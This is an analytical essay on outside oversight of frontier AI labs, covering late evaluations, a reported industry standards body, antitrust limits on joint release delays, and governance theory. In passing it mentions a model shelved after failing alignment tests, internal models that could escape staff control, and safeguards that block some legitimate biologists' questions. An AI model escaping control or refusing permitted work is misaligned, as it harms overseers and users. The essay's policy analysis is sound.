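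No reviewer delayed or stopped a release in any of these cases. METR's November review came nearly four months after the date of the models it assessed. A review this late can expose a mistake and improve the next decision, but a regulator trying to prevent a dangerous release would need the results beforehand.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Even a reviewer with good access depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI also said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

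The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Without the investigation's records, outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A lab needs to protect some information, including from evaluators. But colleagues who saw three researchers lose their jobs in a dispute related to METR may well say less to the next evaluator, whatever the true reason. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz counts the episode among signs of deeper problems at OpenAI. In the same week, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and argued that a lab's culture matters more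 than any specific rule.

Agreeing in advance on what staff may discuss can reduce the danger. On 14 October METR proposed that labs allow evaluators to interview staff in private and be open about any limits on access. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

### Delays that labs chose themselves

Some of the largest recent sacrifices for safety were the labs' own decisions. In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests found major progress in cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). In September it shelved a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had fallen short of the company's standards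 in alignment tests. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have each reported slowing part of their training to improve safety.

Amodei gives a similar example from Anthropic. The company had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. He estimates that Anthropic probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead by waiting. In the meantime, it offered the models to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences. This access was exclusive and privately arranged, but the partners' customers also benefited when the partners fixed weaknesses in their systems.

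These cases suggest that a lab can hold back even when no outsider can force it to. They don't show what the labs would have done without outside pressure, because by August 2026 labs already had legal duties to report incidents, and several embarrassing incidents had drawn attention to the dangers. OpenAI's second delay was also fairly short, since the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Amodei was defending his company against a critic when he listed its sacrifices, so he had reason to choose the most favourable examples.

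A better test would compare each lab's safety spending before and after outsiders gained access, ideally alongside a lab that had admitted no outsiders. The figures for embedded evaluation are for planned spending. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or about $200 million a year. Calvin puts Anthropic's deals for computing power at $500 billion, so Anthropic's minimum of $1 billion would be about 0.2% of that. The comparison is rough because the two figures may cover different periods and evaluation is only one part of safety work.

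Safeguards can lose a lab customers, a loss that doesn't appear in its safety budget. Amodei says Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons also block some legitimate questions from biologists, and that competitors use this to win customers by advertising more permissive models. An audit could confirm that Anthropic's safeguards work and that a rival's are weaker, but it would not bring those customers back. The state laws let each lab write its own safety framework, so a rival that promised weaker safeguards could pass its audit and keep the customers it had won.

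## The labs' joint standards body, antitrust law and the public

If every lab had to meet the same safety standard, none could win customers by promising weaker safeguards. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (September 2026) reported that the three companies were planning a body to write such a standard, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or in early 2027, but as of early December 2026 no reliable report had confirmed a launch. Most of what is known about SAFA comes from unnamed people describing a plan.

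SAFA could become the shared safety programme that individual labs have little reason to build. It could also help three large competitors keep out smaller ones.

### What the authority would do

According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, SAFA would write guidelines for reporting safety incidents, set qualifications for independent auditors, define how labs should carry out their voluntary commitments, and support outside organisations that test models before release.

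Common definitions could affect what an audit catches. Suppose two labs promise to test their models "before deployment", but the first counts use by its own staff as deployment and the second does not. Both could pass an audit, even though the second might use an untested model internally for months. A common definition would remove this difference.

The working group has not agreed whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing, but some in the group think it lacks the resources to examine the most advanced models thoroughly. If SAFA tested models, labs would probably be paying for their own examiner, so they would need to give up choosing who examined them, as Gujarat's factories did.

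Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have already founded a safety nonprofit, the Frontier Model Forum, which identifies good practices, supports research and helps companies and governments share information. OpenAI also supports the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. The labs therefore have places to discuss standards but no body whose standards they must follow. It is unclear whether SAFA would be one, because the reports do not describe how it would enforce anything.

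### How much of FINRA the plan keeps

The idea of a standards body came from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, who proposed one in July 2026. He modeled it on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokerage firms. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, explains that the industry funds FINRA, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it. FINRA also has public representatives on its board and can expel member firms.

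Hassabis wanted labs to submit their models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. The body would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks, biology and deception. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, independent technical experts would hold a majority on the board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

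| | FINRA | Hassabis's July proposal | SAFA, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Industry | Mostly industry | Not reported, but probably the labs |
| Government supervision | SEC | Yes | None |
| Board | Includes public representatives | Independent majority, with seats for industry, government and open-source developers | Undecided |
| Power over firms | Can expel members | Voluntary tests, later compulsory for release in the US | Not set out |

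The July proposal would eventually have let outsiders block a release. The September plan would depend on industry, as FINRA does, but without FINRA's government supervision. It leaves the rest undecided.

In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the plan stalled when a draft executive order did not get enough support inside the Trump administration. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, had opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach agreement within the industry before the government got involved. Some of the labs' representatives still hope for a link with the government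 later.

The labs want a regulator partly out of self-interest. About a month before Hassabis published his proposal, the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 model showed that Washington could switch off the most powerful models overnight. TechCentral describes the proposal as an attempt to ensure that no future shutdown is as chaotic. A lab with billions in revenue at stake would reasonably prefer a predictable test to a sudden shutdown order.

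Without a government agency behind it, SAFA would look more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care than the nuclear industry's INPO, which could take its concerns to a regulator. Expulsion is a serious threat only to a member that needs to belong. Hassabis expects prestige to attract labs, because being tested would mark a developer as one of the most advanced. It might, but prestige is unlikely to keep a lab from leaving when a failed test would delay a product worth billions.

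A stock exchange could also set AI safety standards. *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026), the exchange's announcement published in Traders Magazine on 1 December 2026, describes proposed rules that would require yearly independent examinations and public reports on companies' AI risk policies and safeguards. This plan goes through a government agency, which SAFA would not. But an exchange's listing standards generally bind only the companies that list there, and a lab that disliked them could list elsewhere.

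### Who would run it, and who would have to obey it

The reported candidates for chief executive come from both parties. Sriram Krishnan advised the Trump administration on AI policy, and Arati Prabhakar directed the White House science office under President Biden. The shortlist for chair included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Friedberg, a venture capitalist. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar but not everyone on their list, and that some of the people named may no longer be under consideration.

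Two of the possible scientific advisers show how hard it is to find experts with no ties to the field. Beth Barnes runs METR, which evaluates Anthropic and could need SAFA's approval as an auditor. Paul Christiano advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, so if appointed he would have a role at a lab, the government's testing centre and the industry's standards body. Both know far more about AI risk than most people who could claim independence. SAFA could still use their expertise if it kept them out of decisions about their own organisations.

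Membership is also undecided. According to 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese-language summary of The Information's report, Meta and many open-source developers would probably not be evaluated in the first round, but could be later if their models became capable enough. SAFA itself would set the threshold.

If SAFA left Meta out, Meta could win customers from labs that had accepted delays or stricter safeguards. But if SAFA applied its standards to Meta without giving it a vote, Meta would have to follow rules written by its competitors. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety and argues that each company should be responsible for its own products.

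Smaller developers have similar worries. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he says that AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is over "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whom they protect. Cohere competes with the three labs, so it would gain from lighter rules. But it has also accepted common standards when others helped to write them. In November it signed a declaration with OpenAI, Anthropic, several other companies and six governments that commits them to shared technical standards and some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta did not sign, and that it is unclear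 how anyone would enforce the commitments.

### From sharing tests to agreeing on pace

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if other labs did not, which helps explain why labs want to coordinate. If its argument for dropping the commitment is right, labs can slow down only if they do it together. In September Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier", and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported him.

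Competitors that agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. American courts judge much cooperation between competitors by a test called the rule of reason. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a court asks whether the cooperation stays reasonably close to its legitimate purpose and whether the firms arranged it to serve their own competitive interests. The court can find a violation even if the firms sincerely care about safety.

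In a 2014 policy statement, two federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, as long as companies did not also exchange information about prices, output, customers, costs or business plans. A law firm's briefing on Mondaq applies the same distinction to AI. Sharing a model's weaknesses, incident reports or defensive techniques resembles the cybersecurity case, while discussing release dates, spending on training or the pace of development comes much closer to restraining competition.

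Suppose one lab discovers a way to trick several companies' models into explaining how to make a pathogen. It can probably warn its rivals without legal trouble. Each rival can then decide for itself to delay its next model until it has fixed the problem. But if the labs promise one another that nobody will release a model before March, they have agreed to limit what customers can buy.

A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. An expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that this ruling may prevent courts from weighing harm to competition against other kinds of benefits. If so, a judge convinced that a joint delay would save lives might still have to rule against it.

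The cooperation that is legally safest may do the least to reduce risk. If Gan's model is broadly right and higher safety spending achieves little without a common rule on pace, SAFA could stay within the law by sharing tests but leave most of the danger in place.

Antitrust officials still have good reason to distrust a joint delay. Suppose three labs agree to release their next models a month late (the numbers are invented). Each saves 5 because it no longer has to outspend the others, while customers lose 12 by waiting. If the extra month prevents accidents that would have cost the public 30, the public as a whole gains 18. If it prevents accidents worth only 3, the public loses 9. The labs save a total of 15 in both cases, so their willingness to delay does not show that the delay benefits the public.

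### Exemption, guidance or neither

OpenAI and Anthropic have taken different positions on whether they need an antitrust waiver to work together. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in September that the company had been working with its two rivals on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to do so, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver". The two may have had different kinds of coordination in mind. Lehane was talking about safety work in general, whereas Amodei wanted to discuss the pace of development, which carries more legal risk.

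Current and former antitrust officials mostly oppose an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said he would be "deeply suspicious" of any request for one and compared it to "moat digging", in which labs use regulation to keep challengers out. His predecessor, Lina Khan, thinks existing laws are sufficient to deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that legitimate safety and security work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, invited any lab with a specific concern to discuss it.

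Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November took a similar view, but many wanted the agencies to explain what the law allows. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that harmed competition. The experts' arguments are useful, but their answers can't be treated as a survey of expert opinion because the Chamber, a business lobby, chose whom to ask.

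Companies do lack official guidance. In December 2024 the federal government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described kinds of cooperation that officials would not normally challenge. The FTC and the Justice Department asked for suggestions for new guidelines in February 2026 but had not issued any by July. A lab can still ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a specific plan. The department has also considered publishing new guidance on AI safety.

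Guidance would protect labs from the agencies that issued it, but not from private lawsuits. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* reports that a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. The White House accord commits its signatories to regular meetings on safety standards, which the newsletter suggests might work as the waiver Amodei wanted. That protection would be weak because a voluntary pledge does not change the law, although a company might cite it to show that officials had approved of the meetings.

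### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would change antitrust law. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would let companies share information and also agree to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI. News reports describe it mainly as an exemption for sharing information.

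The exemption would cover serious dangers, such as weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyberattacks, disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of human control and theft of models by hostile states. The companies' exclusive purpose would have to be reducing these risks, though the bill would let "an insubstantial part" of the action have another aim. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they met this test. In the example above, the three labs would need to convince a court that saving 15 was not a substantial part of their reason for the delay.

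Before starting a joint delay, the companies would have to give the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction, but they would not need its approval. The attorney general could ask a court to stop them if they could not prove their purpose, or if the delay seemed likely to increase risk overall, for instance by letting a less careful developer take the lead. The bill's information-sharing part expressly does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts, but the bill does not repeat that limit for joint delays.

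The Justice Department would have to keep the notices secret. Some would describe weaknesses that criminals could exploit, but the secrecy would cover entire notices, so the public might not learn that the labs had agreed to hold back a product, or why. Competitors and customers would struggle to challenge an agreement they did not know about.

Supporters stress the harm of leaving the law unclear. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that American companies are failing to work together against Chinese labs that copy their models' abilities by collecting the models' answers. That is a good argument for protecting companies that share information about attacks, but it does little to justify secret agreements on release dates.

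The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee in July. In mid-September, a person familiar with the matter told reporters that it had become part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) likewise reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. Neither report shows that the exemption will survive negotiations, and Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December.

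### Early access for chosen partners

Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows how one arrangement can both protect the public and favour a few companies. Its members use Anthropic's Mythos model to look for security weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and they share technical information and good practices with one another. They also received exclusive access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described as far more capable than any model the public could use.

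There was good reason to limit access, because a model that finds weaknesses for defenders can also find them for attackers. Giving everyone access on the same day would have eliminated the defenders' head start. The members' repairs also protected people outside the project.

But members also gained an advantage over companies outside the project. According to AI Central, an April analysis in ProMarket, a publication about competition, argued that the arrangement could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. It added that AI companies had a record of overstating security risks to justify restricting access to their models. No court has settled whether Glasswing broke the law. Anthropic released Mythos-class models more widely in June, which limited how long any advantage could last.

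Anthropic could have shared the benefits as widely without choosing all the recipients itself. An independent body could set public criteria for early access, such as maintaining software that many people depend on, and could forbid members to use the model for ordinary product development while others were waiting for access. SAFA could do this, but only if its founding labs did not control the list of recipients, because otherwise three companies would be deciding which of their customers got a head start.

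### Cryptography and private contact with the government

The labs' recent discoveries in cryptography raise a different problem, because the outsider with a say was a government agency with its own interests. OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects private messages and bank payments, and told the US government privately. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency.

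On 3 December the White House repeated the government's view that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Two days later the labs published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. In it they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

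Telling the government first makes sense when publication could help criminals before anyone has a fix. Limiting who sees the details also resembles the sharing of security information that antitrust officials already accept. A joint pause would have been closer to an agreement among the labs on how fast to work, even if an agency had asked for it.

The NSA is a poor substitute for the public. It protects American communications but also collects foreign ones, and a weakness that puts American communications at risk can help it collect foreign ones. People who rely on encryption to protect their messages and savings would want repairs as soon as possible, but an intelligence agency might sometimes want to wait. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser has argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country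 or a few labs. Outsiders cannot tell from the joint statement whether the labs and the agency struck the right balance.

### Where the public stands

None of the reports about SAFA mention a seat for the people who bear the risks. Even Hassabis's July proposal, which named several groups for the board, left them out. Its open-source representatives would speak for developers, and its independent experts might protect the public well, but the public could not choose or remove them.

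Many critics want elected governments to fill this gap. In September, organisations including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders. Their letter, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), asked Congress to have the government, rather than AI companies, set binding standards, and to make independent audits compulsory. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) draws a similar lesson from finance, where he sees only a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, said the White House accord was "no substitute for hard law" (Los Angeles Times, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, 2026).

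The public can also put pressure on labs informally. In October more than 60 popular online creators launched Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. Large campaigns and opinion polls can frighten politicians and embarrass companies, but they don't give anyone a formal voice.

The labs' own experiments with public input have gone a little further than polls. Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans, who could propose rules for its Claude model and vote on them. OpenAI's experiments have also concerned how its models should behave. Participants could influence, for example, how a model handles a disputed political question, but they could not decide whether to train a more powerful model, when to release it, how well to guard it or how much to spend on safety. They also could not force the company to adopt their recommendations.

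A public seat on SAFA would be most useful in judging agreements on pace. In the earlier example, the labs gained equally from a delay that left the public 18 better off and from one that left it 9 worse off. Public representatives would have reason to accept the first and reject the second, because the public would bear both the risk of accidents and the losses from delay. The representatives would need access to the labs' evidence, their own advisers and a vote that the labs could not easily override.

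They would also need to be numerous enough that the labs could not easily win them over with favours. But a larger group would take longer to decide, which matters when new models arrive every few weeks.

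## How firms differ from voters

A public seat on the labs' standards body would carry a vote, but it would lack some of the conditions that make votes effective in elections. Lizzeri and Persico assume that a party has to win over many people, that every vote counts the same, that the winner keeps its promises and that taxes on everyone pay for public goods such as sewers. An AI lab meets few of these conditions by default. Rules could create some of them, and research on companies that answer to more than their shareholders gives some idea of which rules might work.

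### A few labs and a few overseers

Winning an election with favours is expensive because there are so many voters. There are only a few leading AI labs, and few outsiders have any formal say over them. If a lab needs the consent of two bodies and a new law adds a third, the total cost of favours rises by half but may still be tiny compared with the revenue from a new model.

Having few companies to oversee also brings regulators closer to them. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes a study of 96 Australian regulators, which were less likely to prosecute when they oversaw few companies or a single industry, sent the same inspectors to the same companies, or hired many inspectors from the industry. Repeated contact can help both sides, because an inspector and a manager who will meet again have reason to keep their word. But it also gives them time to learn whether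 the other would agree to something corrupt. An AI regulator would oversee a few companies in one industry and would probably hire from them, so it could expect both effects.

Ayres and Braithwaite propose including public-interest groups, such as environmental organisations or trade unions, in regulation. A group would see all the information the regulator sees, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and have the same right as the regulator to take the company to court.

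The right to sue makes capture much more expensive. Suppose a company would gain 10 by cutting corners and can win over any overseer for 3 (the numbers are invented). If the regulator is the only overseer, capture costs 3 and is well worth it. If three other groups can each sue independently, the company has to win over all four overseers for 12, which is more than it would gain. With N groups and a cost of L per overseer, the total is (N + 1)L, while the gain from cutting corners stays the same. If one group refuses every favour, the company has wasted whatever it spent on the others.

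If the same four overseers could act only by majority vote, the company could block action by getting just two of them on its side, at a cost of 6. Separate rights to act therefore protect the public better than seats on a joint body when there are few overseers. Illinois's AI law leaves out this protection by mostly barring private citizens from suing to enforce it.

The right to sue also lets one group undermine useful cooperation between a company and its regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite use a pollution example from the political scientist John Scholz. If the company and the regulator cooperate, the company spends $2 million on a new method that removes 100 tons of sulphur a year. If someone then insists that it also install the equipment the law literally requires, the total removed rises to 125 tons, but the company pays $4 million. A company that expects this will instead do the legal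 minimum under close supervision, which removes only 75 tons and costs $3 million. Similarly, a lab that is sued after volunteering evidence of a dangerous failure may volunteer less next time.

Scholz found that workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states was less effective where workers and unions were more involved. But he measured involvement by complaints to the regulator, and weak enforcement could itself have caused the complaints. Ayres and Braithwaite expect groups to be most combative when they have no other influence, because they can then win only symbolic victories. They had no direct test of their proposal, and in an earlier article, *Tripartism* (1991), they call the case for it "purely theoretical".

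### Equal votes and unequal influence

Influence over a lab depends on money and capability. An investor who can refuse to join the next funding round, or a supplier of computing power, can often get what it wants without a vote. People at risk from the lab's models have nothing comparable to withhold. Florida's largest electricity customers likewise got better terms than households, although both could take part in the same case.

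The law can still give votes to people who have no money in a company. Germany has long done this for workers, and *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) uses a change in the German rules to measure the effect. In a German stock corporation, an executive board runs the company, and a supervisory board appoints, monitors and pays the executives and takes part in major decisions such as large investments. Until 1994, workers elected at least a third of the supervisory board in almost every stock corporation. Parliament then abolished this requirement for corporations with up to 500 employees that were incorporated on or after 10 August 1994, but kept it for older ones. The cut-off date was a last-minute political compromise, so founders had little chance to plan around it.

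Jäger and colleagues compared corporations from the two years before the cut-off with those from the two years after. To check whether something else had changed in 1994, they also compared limited liability companies of the same ages, which the reform did not affect. Corporations with worker directors paid comparable workers 0.4% to 2.3% more, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The main comparison ruled out an effect above 4%, so workers did not use their seats to win much higher pay.

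In the study, corporations with worker directors had roughly 55% to 80% more fixed assets per worker, such as buildings, equipment and patents. This is evidence against another prediction by critics of worker directors, that owners would invest less because workers would take part of the return. The estimates are imprecise, however, and the increase in total fixed assets was not statistically significant. A widely quoted figure of 40% to 50%, in NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* (2020), comes from an earlier version of the research with a larger sample.

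Workers may favour investment because they want the company to last. Berthold Huber, a worker representative on Siemens's supervisory board, said the aim was to protect the company in the long term through investment and innovation. But some of the investment may have been wasteful. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019), in an earlier account of the same research, warn that worker directors might help managers build empires with money that would otherwise go to shareholders.

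The German result shows that giving outsiders votes doesn't have to deter investment, but it is much weaker evidence about safety. A worker director at a lab might well vote for a new data centre, which would count as investment but could speed up the race between labs. The comparison with AI labs is also limited because most of the corporations were small and German workers already had influence through works councils and unions.

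Worker directors may have had too little power to change much. In *What Does Codetermination Do?*, Jäger, Noy and Schoefer reviewed the evidence and found that worker representation had either no effect or small positive effects on workers and companies. One of their explanations is that shareholders who agree with one another can always outvote a minority. In surveys, most worker representatives felt they had no real power over decisions. Being in the minority does give representatives a reason to be moderate, since they must persuade some shareholders to win a vote. Public directors with a third of the seats on a lab's board would be in the same position.

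### When board members want different things

Giving outsiders a majority would solve that problem but make it harder to agree on decisions. Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar, argued in 1988 that investor-owned companies are common partly because investors broadly want the same thing. Worker-owned companies are rarer, and their members have more to disagree about. His *Ownership and Organizational Form* (2006) treats collective decision-making as a separate issue from bearing risk and controlling managers.

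This is a bigger difficulty for AI than for Victorian sewers. In Lizzeri and Persico's model, citizens may differ in income and party loyalty, but they all get the same benefit from the public good. People affected by AI want different things. A patient may want a medical model released early, a security specialist may want it delayed, and an illustrator may care most about payment for the work the lab trained it on. An executive could satisfy some of them with private concessions that do nothing for the others.

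Votes on German boards are reportedly often unanimous, which suggests that mixed membership need not cause deadlock. However, the workers on these boards shared an employer and usually an interest in its survival. A public body for a lab would probably work better with a narrow task, such as judging whether a release is safe enough, than with authority over everything the company does. The contract for Alaska's citizens' council limited its role in this way.

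### Competing for customers while answering to outsiders

A lab has to compete for customers no matter who sits on its board. *Stakeholder Capitalism, Corporate Governance and Firm Value* (Allen, Carletti and Marquez, 2009) models how competition changes when companies also care about employees and suppliers, who would lose if the company failed.

Two companies sell similar products over two periods. Each sets its first price before it knows its exact costs, and it closes if those costs turn out to be higher than the price. A higher price leaves more room for bad luck, so a company that cares more about surviving charges more. The price that both settle on is

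p = [A + bc + (π + K)/(2ε)] / (2b − d).

Here A is the size of the market, b and d measure how strongly customers respond to the company's own price and to its rival's, and c is the expected cost of making one unit. The actual cost can be up to ε above or below c, so raising the price by 1 raises the chance of survival by 1/(2ε). If the company survives, shareholders gain π, the second period's profit. K is the weight the company gives to what employees and suppliers would lose if it closed.

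With the invented values A = 150, b = 2, d = 1, c = 60 and ε = 60, π is 1,800. If both companies care only about shareholders, K is zero and the price is 95. If both set K at 1,800, the price rises to 100. Each company's chance of survival rises from 79% to 83%, and its value to shareholders from 3,350 to 3,500, because neither undercuts the other as much. Customers are worse off, since they pay more and buy 50 units from each company instead of 55.

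The result reverses if companies are unsure about demand rather than costs. A high price then risks leaving a company with no customers, so caring more about survival leads both companies to cut prices, which makes competition fiercer and leaves shareholders worse off.

When costs are the main uncertainty, a company that changes alone does worse than its rival. In the example above, if only one company sets K at 1,800, it charges 99 and its rival charges 96. The rival's value to shareholders rises by 142, while that of the company that changed rises by only 7, because the rival benefits from softer competition without holding back as much. When demand is the main uncertainty, both companies lose, but the one that changes loses less than its rival as long as K is fairly small. If labs mainly faced uncertain costs and only one lab gave outsiders a voice, most of the benefit might go to its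 competitors, which would be a reason to require every lab to do the same.

The model is about prices, so applying it to safety takes some care. Employees and suppliers want the company to survive, whereas people at risk from its AI systems may not mind if it closes. If the main threat to a lab were losing customers to a faster rival, employees on its board might press for an earlier release. Softer competition could give labs more time for safety work, but whether a new board member pushes for that work or for a faster release depends on what that person stands to lose.

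### Outsiders cannot vote a lab out

Voters can replace a government they dislike while public services continue, but outsiders who dislike how a lab handles risk have no alternative leadership to put in charge of its models. A government could shut the lab down, but that would also cut off its customers. Washington's shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 showed that this power exists, but a shutdown is a clumsy response to an overdue test or an incomplete report.

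Ayres and Braithwaite explain why a regulator with only one drastic penalty can be weak. If it can only take a television station off the air, it will rarely do so, and the station knows this. They recommend responses that escalate each time the company refuses to comply, from persuasion and a warning letter through fines and prosecution to suspension and finally loss of the licence. An AI regulator could similarly begin by ordering a new test, then fine the lab, then restrict one risky feature, and suspend the whole model only if those steps failed.

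The behavior of the 96 Australian agencies is loosely consistent with this idea. Some of those with the greatest powers, such as closing a business or stopping production on an oil rig, almost never used them and relied on quiet pressure. The study could not measure whether these agencies achieved more than the others, so they might have held back because the threat was credible or because they were reluctant to act.

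Replacing a lab's directors is the nearest equivalent to an election. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can do this because it elects most of the board, but the public does not choose the trustees. A charter could let affected groups choose some of the trustees, and the lab would keep operating if its leadership changed.

Lizzeri and Persico also assume that parties keep their election promises, but a lab can rewrite a voluntary policy. The Bangladesh Accord showed that a contract can make a firm's promises enforceable, because it let unions take brands to binding arbitration. Labs could sign similar contracts with public bodies, though each would still need renewing.

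### Overseers have no secret ballot

A secret ballot makes buying votes risky because the buyer cannot check how anyone voted. But auditors and public representatives act publicly, so a lab can read an auditor's report before deciding whom to hire next, and it can offer a helpful representative a grant or a job. Gujarat's factories had this kind of influence over their auditors.

Letting public representatives vote in secret would make their votes harder to buy, but the people they represent could no longer tell whether a representative had sold their vote. Ayres and Braithwaite instead rely on several groups competing for the seat. A group's members could replace a representative who became too friendly with the company, and new groups could form if the existing ones all gave in to the company. This only works if members can find out what their representatives agreed to, so it would work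 poorly for an evaluator who has to keep most of a lab's evidence secret.

Someone also has to choose the groups. In their notes to *Tripartism*, Ayres and Braithwaite mention two proposals by other scholars. Political parties could state in their election programmes which groups they would empower, or the state could give every citizen a voucher that directs public money to a group of their choice. Vouchers would do the most to correct unequal influence, because every citizen would have one regardless of wealth. The groups also wouldn't have to depend on the labs for money.

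Critics doubt that such groups would serve everyone. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite take too little account of the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence. *Empowering Stakeholders* concludes that this kind of collaboration is likely to be stable only when the issue is local, the groups are willing to cooperate, and mainstream groups can exclude fringe ones. Alaska's council comes close to meeting these conditions, but a lab whose models reach people worldwide does not.

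In *Virtuous Capture*, Wansley proposes making use of groups' self-interest. If powerful companies are blocking a justified rule, he argues, the best strategy may be to strengthen groups that would profit from the rule in the long run. Insurers that cover cyberattacks, for example, would have a lasting reason to demand safer models, much as the nuclear industry's insurer had reason to care about inspections. Such groups are harder to buy off because they have money at stake, but they will push for the rules that earn them the most. A testing company would want more tests, whether or not the tests were useful.

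### Labs can withdraw or keep models internal

A lab that dislikes a rule can move its offices, withhold a product from the place that made the rule, or keep a model for its own staff. Moving offices achieves little against the American state laws, which cover any model that people in the state can use. Withholding a product works better in a small market, where following the rule may cost the lab more than it earns. A large jurisdiction or a group of states can therefore demand much more than a small state acting alone.

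Internal use is harder to oversee than public release, because rules that begin at release have no effect on a model that never leaves the company. Staff could still use that model to speed up research, and it could escape their control. Outsiders need rights that begin during training, or evaluators with access to internal models. METR has that access at Anthropic, but only by agreement with the company.

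Some rules give companies little reason to leave. German founders could always avoid worker directors by setting up a small limited liability company instead of a stock corporation. If this requirement had been a heavy burden, more founders should have chosen stock corporations once new ones were exempt, but Jäger and colleagues found no such jump. However, giving workers a third of board seats is a light obligation, and a veto over profitable releases would give a lab a much stronger reason to avoid the rule.

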